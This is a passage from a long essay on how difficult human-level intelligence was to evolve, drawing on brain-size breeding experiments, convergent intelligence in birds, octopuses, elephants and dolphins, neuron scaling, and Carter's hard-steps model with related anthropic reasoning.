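The guppies' response seems to have had a fairly simple genetic basis. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traced it to a change in how active one gene is. Arold describes a similar effect in mice involving Pax6, a gene whose product switches other genes on and off. When researchers gave mice a more human-like pattern of Pax6 activity, the developing cortex produced more of the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, and eventually more neurons. The experiment shows that a mouse already has most of what it needs to make extra neurons, though having them does not necessarily make it more capable.

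Humans also have genes of their own that enlarge the cortex. ARHGAP11B arose as a partial copy of an older gene after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. When researchers put it into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, the fetuses developed a larger cortex that had begun to fold. The NOTCH2NL genes, which also arose by copying, keep the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions of them.

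Copying errors are a common type of mutation, and a few of them had a large effect on the human cortex, which counts against the idea that enlarging it required an elaborate new design. But the chimpanzee lineage has had just as long to acquire working versions of these genes and has none. The genes alone cannot show whether the right errors never happened there, or whether they did and the carriers left fewer descendants because they could not feed a larger brain.

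The human brain also looks like an enlarged primate brain in its neuron count. It has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number predicted by scaling up a monkey or ape brain to the same size. According to Arold, humans reach that size mainly by continuing the fast brain growth of the fetus into early infancy, and their ratio of neurons to astrocytes, the cells that support neurons, is similar to that of other primates. The brain of the aye-aye, a lemur, has changed more from the ancestral mammalian pattern than the human brain has.

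The neocortex grew more than other parts of the brain, so the scaling was not perfectly even. Measurements of size and cell numbers could also miss small but important changes in wiring, just as changing a few lines of a computer program can greatly change what it does. Still, these measurements limit how much the human design can differ from that of apes. Evolution left the cell types and general layout much the same.

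### Brains that shrink

Many lineages have evolved smaller or simpler brains. Bats that fly fast through open air seem to have smaller brains than their ancestors, while bats that manoeuvre among trees have evolved larger ones. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca without large predators, had a brain about half the size of a similar-sized mainland relative's. Domestic pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boars, after allowing for body size. Farmers feed and protect pigs, which probably makes a large brain less useful. But they have also bred pigs for heavy bodies, so part of the difference may have little to do with intelligence.

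Koalas have smaller and smoother brains than kangaroos and wallabies. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) connects this with their diet of eucalyptus leaves, which are poisonous and low in nutrients, and with their sleeping up to 22 hours a day. As with leaf-eating monkeys, it is unclear whether koalas had less use for a large brain or could no longer get enough energy from their food to support one.

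Parasites have simplified much further. Tapeworms evolved from free-living animals and became simpler once they lived inside a host. Myxozoans, which are microscopic, descend from jellyfish-like animals and have lost many of the genes used to build a nervous system. If their surroundings changed so that a brain became useful, they could hardly evolve one quickly, so low payoff in the past can create a design problem later.

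The barnacle *Sacculina* separates the two explanations better, because it still builds a brain. Its free-swimming larva uses a small brain to find a crab and choose where to attach. It then injects a mass of cells into the crab and leaves the rest of its body behind, including the brain. The adult grows through the crab like a root system and has no brain. Difficult design cannot explain this loss, because every *Sacculina* has already built a brain as a larva. The adult has no use for one, because it lives inside its food and never has to move.

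Some shrews, moles and stoats show a temporary version of the same change. Their brains shrink by up to 25 per cent each autumn and regrow in spring. The animals perform worse on cognitive tests in winter but need less energy when food is scarce. Since they regrow the tissue every year, it must be useful in summer, but a few months of poor food are apparently enough for its energy use to outweigh its benefit.

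Intelligence can also harm an animal by changing how it behaves. Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested how quickly pheasant chicks could reverse something they had learned, and then released them. The chicks that reversed their learning quickly were less likely to survive. The birds lived on managed land with reliable feeders, and the researchers think the more flexible ones explored further, which exposed them to predators. On land without feeders, the flexible birds might have done better than the rest.

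### From small steps to large ones

If an ape's brain grew as fast as the guppies' brains did, it would reach human size in about 50 generations. This assumes that the large-brained lines account for half of the 9 per cent gap that opened up in two generations, an increase of about 2.2 per cent per generation. At that rate, a brain of 450 cubic centimetres would triple in about 50 generations, because 1.022⁵⁰ is roughly 3. Hominins took something like two million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years each, so their brains grew about 2,000 times more slowly on average.

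No lineage could keep increasing its brain size as fast as the guppies did once it had used up its initial variation. But hominins had a very long time to acquire new mutations, so a shortage of variants for size alone probably doesn't explain why they evolved larger brains so slowly. They may instead have had to wait for better food and more help with children, or for rare changes in how the brain worked that made a larger one worth having. The experiments suggest that variants for larger brains are plentiful, but they did not measure how often changes arise that put a larger brain to better use.

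They also improved abilities that the animals already had, rather than producing a new kind of learning. With enough training, Mery and Kawecki's control flies reached about the same learning scores as the selected flies. But the selected flies learned faster, and they still avoided the bitter fruit after three hours, whereas the controls had lost most of their response within one hour.

Boussard and colleagues tested whether larger brains would give guppies something closer to a new ability. They trained 96 females from the seventh generation of the brain-size lines to look for food under either a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour every 30 trials, ten times in all. An animal that works out the general rule, to try the other colour as soon as the old one stops yielding food, should make fewer mistakes with each switch, as some species do.

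The large-brained guppies were no better than the small-brained ones at learning the first colour, but they learned the new colour faster after each switch. They also remembered the old colour better after a two-day break, which made them more likely to choose wrongly on the first trial. Neither group learned the rule, and both made more mistakes with successive switches. On the last day of the tenth switch, large-brained females chose correctly 68 per cent of the time and small-brained females 63 per cent, where chance was 50.

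The task may have been too hard for guppies, in which case it could not have revealed a difference in strategy. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by about 12 per cent in neuron number, which Boussard and colleagues conclude is too little to produce the differences in strategy seen between species. Dornhaus notes that human brains consist of the same cell types as other animals' brains and suggests that enough extra cells or connections may produce abilities that differ in kind. If so, a guppy with a much larger brain might learn the rule. But if the rule depends on circuits that guppies lack, that guppy would only learn each colour faster.

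## Which cognitive abilities evolved more than once

Biologists can study how readily new abilities evolve by looking at convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Breeding experiments show only how readily a species improves abilities it already has.

We can't tell from human existence alone how hard intelligence was to evolve. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans would exist whether or not the abilities intelligence requires had also evolved in crows or octopuses. If one of those abilities did evolve there, it was probably not extremely hard to evolve.

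Suppose that 1,000 lineages outside human ancestry could have evolved flexible problem-solving, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of at least one success would be about one in a thousand, and the probability of four would be about 1 in 24 trillion. If four did succeed, a chance of about one in 250 per lineage is far more believable. However, this calculation treats the lineages as independent, and animals that share ancestors are not fully independent.

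### Crows and parrots

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Some birds have since become highly intelligent. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), ravens plan for the future, crows count and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* rates crows and parrots as cognitively equal to chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

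In the best-known experiment, a New Caledonian crow called Betty had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube using only a straight piece of wire. Without any training, she bent the wire into a hook in nine trials out of ten. Later tests found that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend their tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit of her species rather than inventing a solution.

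For much of the twentieth century, anatomists assumed that birds could not think in this way because they have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cerebral cortex. A bird's forebrain consists largely of clusters of neurons instead. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that neurons in one group of these clusters, the dorsal ventricular ridge, connect to one another much as neurons in the neocortex do. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which suggested that the two structures had evolved separately.

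If Karten was right, the circuit evolved once, in an ancestor that humans share with crows. Its evolution might then have been extremely improbable, and the cleverness of crows would be little evidence of how hard the circuit was to evolve.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tracked when and where neurons form in chick embryos. They labelled new neurons at three stages, recorded where each batch ended up, and compared the results with mice and geckos. All three animals have a circuit with three parts. The first part receives signals from the senses, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

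This circuit develops differently in chicks and mice. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in a mouse's cortex they form after some other neurons. The combining neurons form last in the mouse, while the last neurons to form in the chick's ridge aren't part of the circuit. The part of the embryo that produces the ridge in a chick mostly produces the smell cortex and part of the amygdala in a mammal. Geckos have two such circuits, one that forms in the same order as in mammals and one in the same order as in the chick's ridge. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to work in similar ways.

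In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares these circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison suggests a limit to the finding, because birds and bats evolved wings separately but both made them from an inherited forelimb.

Birds and mammals inherited some parts of their forebrain circuits from a common ancestor. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, another 2025 study, compared individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share with the other animals most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down other neurons. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged except in the hippocampal region. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence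 how the neocortex or the ridge develops.

Researchers still disagree about how much else is shared. *The evolution of basal progenitors in the developing non-mammalian brain* proposed in 2016 that birds and mammals may have inherited a type of dividing cell that increases the number of neurons. But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart in the chick pallium to the cells that do this in the mouse neocortex. Researchers also disagree about whose theory the 2025 results support. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, thinks they show that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks they fit Karten's ideas better.

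Evolution probably assembled the advanced circuit at least twice from a partly shared set of parts. The results are similar, and birds even process vision in a similar order to mammals. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes one bird brain region that handles colour and orientation and passes its output to another that recognises objects and learns categories. Tosches infers that there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. If so, workable designs are scarce, but evolution can still find them, presumably because partial versions are already useful.

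### Octopuses, elephants and toothed whales

Octopuses are a more independent case. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, but roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. Arold notes that the octopus's large nervous system evolved from an ordinary set of invertebrate genes and required only that a handful of gene families expand and the genome be somewhat rearranged.

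In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch a trained octopus choose between a red ball and a white one. When later left alone with the two balls, the observers consistently chose the colour they had seen the other animal choose. They also learned faster than the trained animals had. The result held for both colours, so an inborn preference for one doesn't explain it. But the observers may not have understood what the other octopus was doing, because seeing it attack a ball may have just drawn their attention to that colour.

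Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago. Elephants have the same six-layered cortex as other mammals, but an unusually large share of their neurons is in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk.

In 2011, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested pairs of Asian elephants with a table of food that they could move only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slid out. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and they mostly did not pull when the partner could not reach its end. This control matters because two animals can pull at the same moment without either taking account of the other. Rooks, members of the crow family, solved a similar task when both birds were at the rope, but a rook that arrived first did not wait.

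The dolphin and human lineages separated roughly 90 million years ago. In an experiment Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues reported in 2018, two dolphins had to swim across a lagoon and press separate underwater buttons within a second of each other. They succeeded even when one set off up to 20 seconds before the other, and in later trials they pressed the buttons an average of 0.37 seconds apart. Dolphins and elephants can therefore both learn to time an action to a partner's, although their last common ancestor was a small early mammal.

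It is less certain how a dolphin's brain compares with an ape's. Earlier studies estimated 15 billion cortical neurons in a harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in a pilot whale, against 16 billion in humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think these studies examined too little tissue. The earlier minke whale study, for example, extrapolated from at most 215 counted neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict only 4.7 billion cortical neurons for a killer whale and 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, fewer than the 6 to 7 billion of a chimpanzee. But they base these predictions on data from whales' hoofed relatives and one minke whale, which is not a toothed whale like the killer whale and pilot whale.

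Whale brains may also have grown for reasons unrelated to intelligence. According to one hypothesis, they became large about 32 million years ago, when the oceans cooled, because a brain with more heat-producing cells could keep working in cold water. If so, their size is not evidence that selection repeatedly favoured intelligence. The dolphins' performance would still be evidence that their abilities can evolve.

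### How often neuron numbers rose

*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compares neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, including new counts for 107 reptile species and 37 bird species. For their body size, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles. A goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has 164 million neurons, about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

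Kverková and colleagues found only four major increases in neuron numbers relative to body size in more than 300 million years. They occurred at the origin of mammals, at the origin of birds, in primates, and in the group of land birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks. For a given brain mass, monkeys and apes evolved about as many neurons as those land birds, and both have more than most other mammals and birds.

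Four increases in 300 million years could mean that suitable variants are rare. Kverková and colleagues favour an explanation based on energy. Neurons use energy even when inactive, which is a serious burden for a reptile that survives by using very little. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much that the same neurons increase its needs by a smaller percentage, and they may help it find enough extra food to replace the energy they use. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with an unusually low metabolic rate, fits this explanation because the density of neurons in its forebrain is similar to a reptile's.

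The number of increases also depends on the method. *Scaling and Neuronal Counts Evolutionary Dynamics across Amniotes* (Sansalone, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) found five changes in how fast neuron numbers evolved across 201 species. The rate rose in three groups (primates, the group that contains ducks and chickens, and the group that contains carnivores and hoofed mammals) and fell in two (turtles, and lizards and snakes). The two studies measured different things, but only primates show a major change in both, so the exact count of four deserves little weight.

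### Why these animals stopped short of human-level intelligence

Some components of human-level intelligence have evolved elsewhere. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and Arold describes strong parallels with how infants learn to speak, both in the brain circuits and in genes such as FOXP2. Apes, elephants, whales and some birds all seem to show play, grief and some understanding of number. Yet none of them accumulates technology. All four lineages in the table have plausible low-payoff reasons for this, and all but the birds also have a plausible design reason:

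| Lineage | Why more intelligence might not pay | Why the design might not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and parrots | A heavier brain makes flying harder | No obvious limit in neuron density |
| Octopuses | They live briefly and have no parents to learn from | Their nerve fibres lack the insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrates |
| Elephants | They breed very slowly, with pregnancies of almost two years | A larger cortex gains few neurons |
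| Toothed whales | They have no hands, and fire is impossible under water | A larger cortex gains few neurons |

Estimates of cortical neuron numbers can make the entries for elephants and whales more precise. In most mammals, neurons become more thinly spread as the cortex grows, but in primates they stay fairly dense. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate the number of cortical neurons from brain mass in grams, M, as about 25 million × M^0.60 in whales and their hoofed relatives, 23 million × M^0.65 in elephants and their relatives, and 27 million × M^0.93 in primates. The table shows what these formulas imply.

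| Group | Extra cortical neurons when brain mass doubles | Brain mass needed for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whales and hoofed mammals | 52% | 46 kg |
| Elephants and their relatives | 57% | 23 kg |
| Primates | 91% | 0.9 kg |

The primate formula overestimates the weight of the human brain, which is about 1.5 kilograms. The other two figures far exceed the brain weight of any real animal, since even a sperm whale's brain weighs only about 8 kilograms. Still, if human-level intelligence needs around 16 billion cortical neurons, an elephant could not reach it by growing a larger brain of the same type.

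This is the best evidence for the design-difficulty explanation in these lineages, but it has two weaknesses. First, the denser arrangement evolved in both birds and primates, so it can't be extraordinarily hard to evolve. Second, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have the primate arrangement and also didn't reach human-level intelligence. Their brains could apparently have gained neurons efficiently by growing, as the human brain did, so food and slow breeding seem to explain their shortage of neurons better than design does.

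Birds are a similar case. Kverková and colleagues suggest that flight requires many neurons in the cerebellum but rules out a much larger brain. A crow's brain may therefore have a design that would work well at a larger scale but would then be too large for flight. However, neuron density is only one part of a design. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possible limits of animal brains to those of chess programs, which beat people at chess but use algorithms that are hard to adapt to other tasks. A crow's way of solving problems might have a similar limit that a neuron count wouldn't show.

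Comparing species that share a brain design but differ in neuron number could help separate the explanations. If parrot species with progressively larger brains kept showing new kinds of ability, a limit in the design would look less likely. Another approach would be to study lineages that no longer face a particular constraint. A flightless parrot can carry a heavier head, so if weight were the only obstacle, its lineage should evolve a larger brain. The kakapo of New Zealand is flightless, but one plant-eating species is a poor test, because it may have had little use for more intelligence.

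Researchers could simulate a network modeled on a bird's forebrain and enlarge it without the demands of flying, finding food or raising young. Niklas Kempynck, who led the study of shared DNA, told Quanta Magazine that he would like to see whether people can build artificial intelligence "from a bird perspective". If the network gained new abilities as it grew, that would be evidence that the bird's design scales and that its way of life limited it. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the simulation might have left out something important.

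### Luck that separate lineages could share

Lineages that evolved the same ability separately may all have benefited from one improbable event in a shared ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved many times but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and depend on some of the same genes, including PAX6, to develop. The common ancestor of animals with eyes already had these proteins and genes. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans may have been both essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. Neurons are a more obvious candidate, because every intelligent animal inherited them.

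Elephants, dolphins and apes did not evolve intelligence entirely independently, because they all inherited warm blood, a layered cortex and nursing from a common ancestor. Crows and parrots share less of this inheritance, and octopuses almost none. The octopus is therefore stronger evidence that intelligence can evolve from a simple nervous system than another intelligent mammal would be, even though its abilities are less like a human's.

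Different mental processes can also produce similar behaviour. Rooks and elephants both pulled together with a partner, but when researchers delayed the partner, the elephants waited and the rooks did not. Experiments can rule out simple explanations one at a time, but they can't show that two species solve a problem in the same way. To the extent that their methods differ, the ease of evolving a crow's intelligence is a weaker guide to the ease of evolving the kind that led to humans.

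The absence of a second technological species is also weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and Shulman and Bostrom include the other hominins among them. Humans also already fill the role of dominant tool-user, which would make it hard for a later species to evolve into it. If the first technological species usually blocks rivals in these ways, most such species will find themselves alone, even on planets where human-level intelligence evolves easily. This doesn't explain why elephants or dolphins didn't become technological before humans, but whichever species is first will always find that no other preceded it.

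Repeated evolution in several lineages outside human ancestry is strong evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow, an elephant or an ape does not require extraordinary luck. But it provides little evidence about how hard it was to evolve the first neurons, which all these lineages share, or to get from an ape's abilities to a human's, which only one lineage is known to have done.

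## What the timing of evolution can reveal about its difficulty

Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old, and a species able to develop technology appeared only at the end of that time. This timing does not reliably show how long evolution usually takes to produce such a species, because nobody could have made the same observation on a planet where evolution failed to produce one.

### The observation selection effect

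Everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on nine in ten planets with life or on one in a trillion. The resulting bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the effect also covers everything intelligence required, such as the first cells and the first neurons, because observers will find these in their past however unlikely they were.

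Like repeated evolution, the timing of evolution can still be useful evidence. People were bound to find that intelligence evolved before their planet became uninhabitable, but it didn't have to evolve at any particular time before then.

Some researchers think the selection effect is weaker than this. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's argument about the origin of life. Before life began, Earth was indistinguishable from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so Whitmire treats it as a representative sample and counts the later appearance of life as evidence that life arises easily. This reasoning would be right if someone had picked Earth at random before life began and then watched it. But people study Earth because they live on it, and could not have picked a planet where life never began.

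### Carter's argument and the hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the age of the Earth, a little under five billion years, with the lifetime of the Sun, about ten billion. A star's lifetime depends on its fuel, which has no obvious connection to how fast animals evolve. The typical time needed to evolve intelligent observers could therefore be far shorter or far longer than the Sun's lifetime, and it would be a coincidence if the two were similar.

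If intelligent life typically evolved in far less time than a star lasts, observers should usually find themselves on a young planet. If it typically took far longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would do so before their star burned out, often late. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. Carter concluded that intelligent life typically takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, and is therefore rare.

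Carter attributed the long typical time to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) defines a hard step as one that would happen eventually but is improbable in the time available. For example, throwing two sixes in a row takes an average of 42 throws of a die, so it is hard for someone who has only a dozen throws but easy with hundreds.

In the simplest version of the model, the steps must occur in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous one is complete. If a planet stays habitable for time T and intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

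On the planets that succeed, the average gap between hard steps is

T ÷ (n + 1)

however difficult each step is. To see why, take a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years on a planet that is habitable for five billion. If the step happens at all, it is about as likely to happen in one million-year period as in any other. The same is true of a step with an expected wait of 100 trillion years. The harder step succeeds about a thousand times less often, but its date is just as evenly spread when it does succeed. The dates of n hard steps therefore behave like n points placed at random on a line, which divide it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The last piece is the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

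The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks in *The Great Filter* (1998). Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have between one and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. A LessWrong page on the argument, *great filter*, gives the average times:

| Lock | Expected time with no limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
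|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about as long as usual. The last two differ tenfold in difficulty but take the same time, and Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock expected to take a million years would be hard to tell apart from them. The timing of evolutionary steps can therefore help separate easy steps from hard ones, but not hard steps from almost impossible ones.

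The same mathematics is well tested in medicine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers have used it since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically requires six or seven mutations in one cell. The expected wait for each mutation is much longer than a human life, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often acquires all the mutations anyway. Doctors can observe many patients, including those who never develop cancer, while biologists have only one planet with life to study, and it is one where intelligence evolved.

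### The number of hard steps and their dates

The time left over gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter at first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two. Later climate research indicated that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot in about one billion years. Using a total habitable period of nearly six billion years, Carter revised his estimate to between four and eight hard steps, with five or six fitting best.

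Random variation makes any such estimate imprecise. Hanson and colleagues get about four hard steps when they apply the formula to the 1.1 billion years that remain, but about twelve when they apply it to the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared.

The short gap before life appeared is also weaker evidence that life begins easily than Sagan thought. As *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains, if observers require steps that usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, they will exist only where those steps happened unusually early. If several more hard steps had to follow the origin of life, then life must have begun early on any planet with observers, even if its origin was extremely improbable.

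Timing is more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of hard steps. If a fifth of the habitable period remains, the chance that the last of n hard steps would have happened this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, about 1 per cent for 20, and one in five billion for 100. So the dates are strong evidence against intelligence having needed hundreds of very unlikely steps, for example in the design of the brain.

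The timing of evolution also limits how much of any luck in human evolution could be recent. About six million years have passed since the split from chimpanzees, less than a seven-hundredth of Earth's history. If there were six hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other five also fell within those six million years is about 0.7 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has very probably been at most one hard step since the split, so most of any extreme difficulty would lie earlier, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells.

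That still leaves room for one recent step of any difficulty. Carter counted the large human brain as the last hard step, but the dates do not require this. The last hard step could instead have been the origin of animals, more than half a billion years ago, and everything since then could have evolved at an ordinary pace.

The limit also assumes that evolution never loses a completed step. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, then on planets that complete all the hard steps, those steps cluster closer to the present, and the last 500 million years may include some that researchers have overlooked. This weakens the case against recent hard steps, although the six million years since the human and chimpanzee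 lineages split are a small part of that period.

The dates would show no sign of the early dead end described above, in which the first nervous systems to evolve can't develop into human-level intelligence. Planets where this happens never produce observers. On planets that avoid it, if nervous systems always evolve quickly, evolution follows the same timetable as it would if every kind of nervous system could lead to human-level intelligence. Hanson and colleagues call an event like this a "try-once" step, because it succeeds or fails immediately, with no second chance. Intelligence could therefore be extraordinarily hard to design without the timing showing any sign of it.

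### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The argument so far has assumed that our existence is no evidence about how often intelligence evolves, but philosophers disagree about this. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things being equal, they should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

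Take a universe with a billion life-bearing planets and two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. On one, intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, and on the other, on one in a million. If all civilisations are the same size, the two rules give these results:

| Intelligence evolves on | Civilisations | Probability under Self-Sampling alone | Probability with Self-Indication added |
|---|---|---|---|
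| 1 planet in 10 | 100 million | 50% | 99.999% |
| 1 planet in a million | 1,000 | 50% | 0.001% |

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, finding that intelligence evolved on your planet does not favour either hypothesis, because every observer would find this under both. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the first hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the second, because it implies 100,000 times as many observers.

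The harder it is for intelligence to evolve under a hypothesis, the more strongly the Self-Indication Assumption favors easy evolution over it. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence hypothesis puts the chance of intelligence evolving at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the other evidence made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false.

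The Self-Indication Assumption draws a strong conclusion from our existence alone. It also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided there was any prior chance of this being true. The Self-Sampling Assumption has a different problem. Its results can depend on which observers belong in the group, and there is no agreed way to decide.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our late arrival favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. The assumption still almost rules out extreme difficulty, and timing matters much more to people who reject it.

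### An estimate from the fossil record

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of up to four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each would normally take. They started by assuming that the expected time for each could be anywhere from about the time a bacterium takes to divide to ten billion billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that observers can only see histories in which the transitions all happened while the planet was habitable.

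These are the results for a version with three transitions, leaving out sexual reproduction:

| Chance of completing all three while Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in a trillion trillion | 84% | 30% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare, but their starting assumptions already put about half the probability on its chance of evolving being below one in a trillion. The dates then ruled out very fast transitions, but they fit an expected wait of a trillion years about as well as one a million times longer. How the remaining probability is divided therefore depends heavily on the longest expected wait the researchers allowed. If they had excluded expected waits of more than about 16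 billion years, chances above 1 in 100 would have received half of the final probability instead of 0.2 per cent.

They consider such a low limit unreasonable because so little is known about how these transitions happened. They may be right, but the dates are not evidence for or against this judgement about biology. They also acknowledge that adopting the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse their result.

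### Did the environment set the schedule?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly, partly because it was "hard to think of any particular reason" why it would then have arrived so late on Earth. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that there are several possible geological reasons. They propose that there may be no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because Earth was not suitable for them earlier.

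The main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached this level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history. Keeping a fire burning in the open takes about 88 per cent of today's level. Animals and complex cells can live on much less, but probably could not have evolved before oxygen began to accumulate, more than two billion years ago.

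Mills and colleagues accept that the history of life looks like a series of hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These origins are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. Each also seems to have happened only once, which has made it look improbable.

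However, a single surviving example does not show that an event was improbable. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthesis in a very similar way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have realised that such an event had happened twice.

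Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that oxygen was likely to rise once photosynthesis evolved, as some models of Earth's chemistry suggest. If oxygen rose by luck, its rise was itself a hard step, though a geological one rather than a biological one. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, which astronomers could test.

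Carter had considered the oxygen objection in 2007. If Earth became suitable for large animals only within the last billion years, and will stay suitable for another billion, then humans again arrived about halfway through the available time, and the model still implies one or two hard steps. Carter also thought it more likely that oxygen rose because of earlier hard steps. Sexual reproduction, for example, may have produced more varied life, whose buried remains held carbon that would otherwise have combined with oxygen.

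On the dates that Mills and colleagues use, Earth became habitable for humans about 400 million years ago, when oxygen reached the necessary level, and will remain so for about another billion years. If a single hard step had to happen within those 1.4 billion years, it would have happened this early on 29 per cent of the planets where it happened in time. The timing therefore gives little reason to think there was a hard step after oxygen rose, but it does not rule one out. A shortage of oxygen can explain why intelligence did not evolve earlier, but not how likely it was to evolve once there was enough.

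In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, his reply to the reassessment, Hanson still thinks that roughly three to nine hard steps explain Earth's history reasonably well, but he accepts that there could have been fewer if evolution spent part of the time waiting for suitable conditions. This makes the number of steps less certain, but it doesn't settle how rare intelligence is, because one sufficiently hard step would make it extremely rare.

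Opinion remains divided. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that the criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of Hanson's work on alien civilisations, which relies on hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the same criticism but still proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. Carter suggested similar candidates in 1983, namely the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

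### Waiting until intelligence is useful

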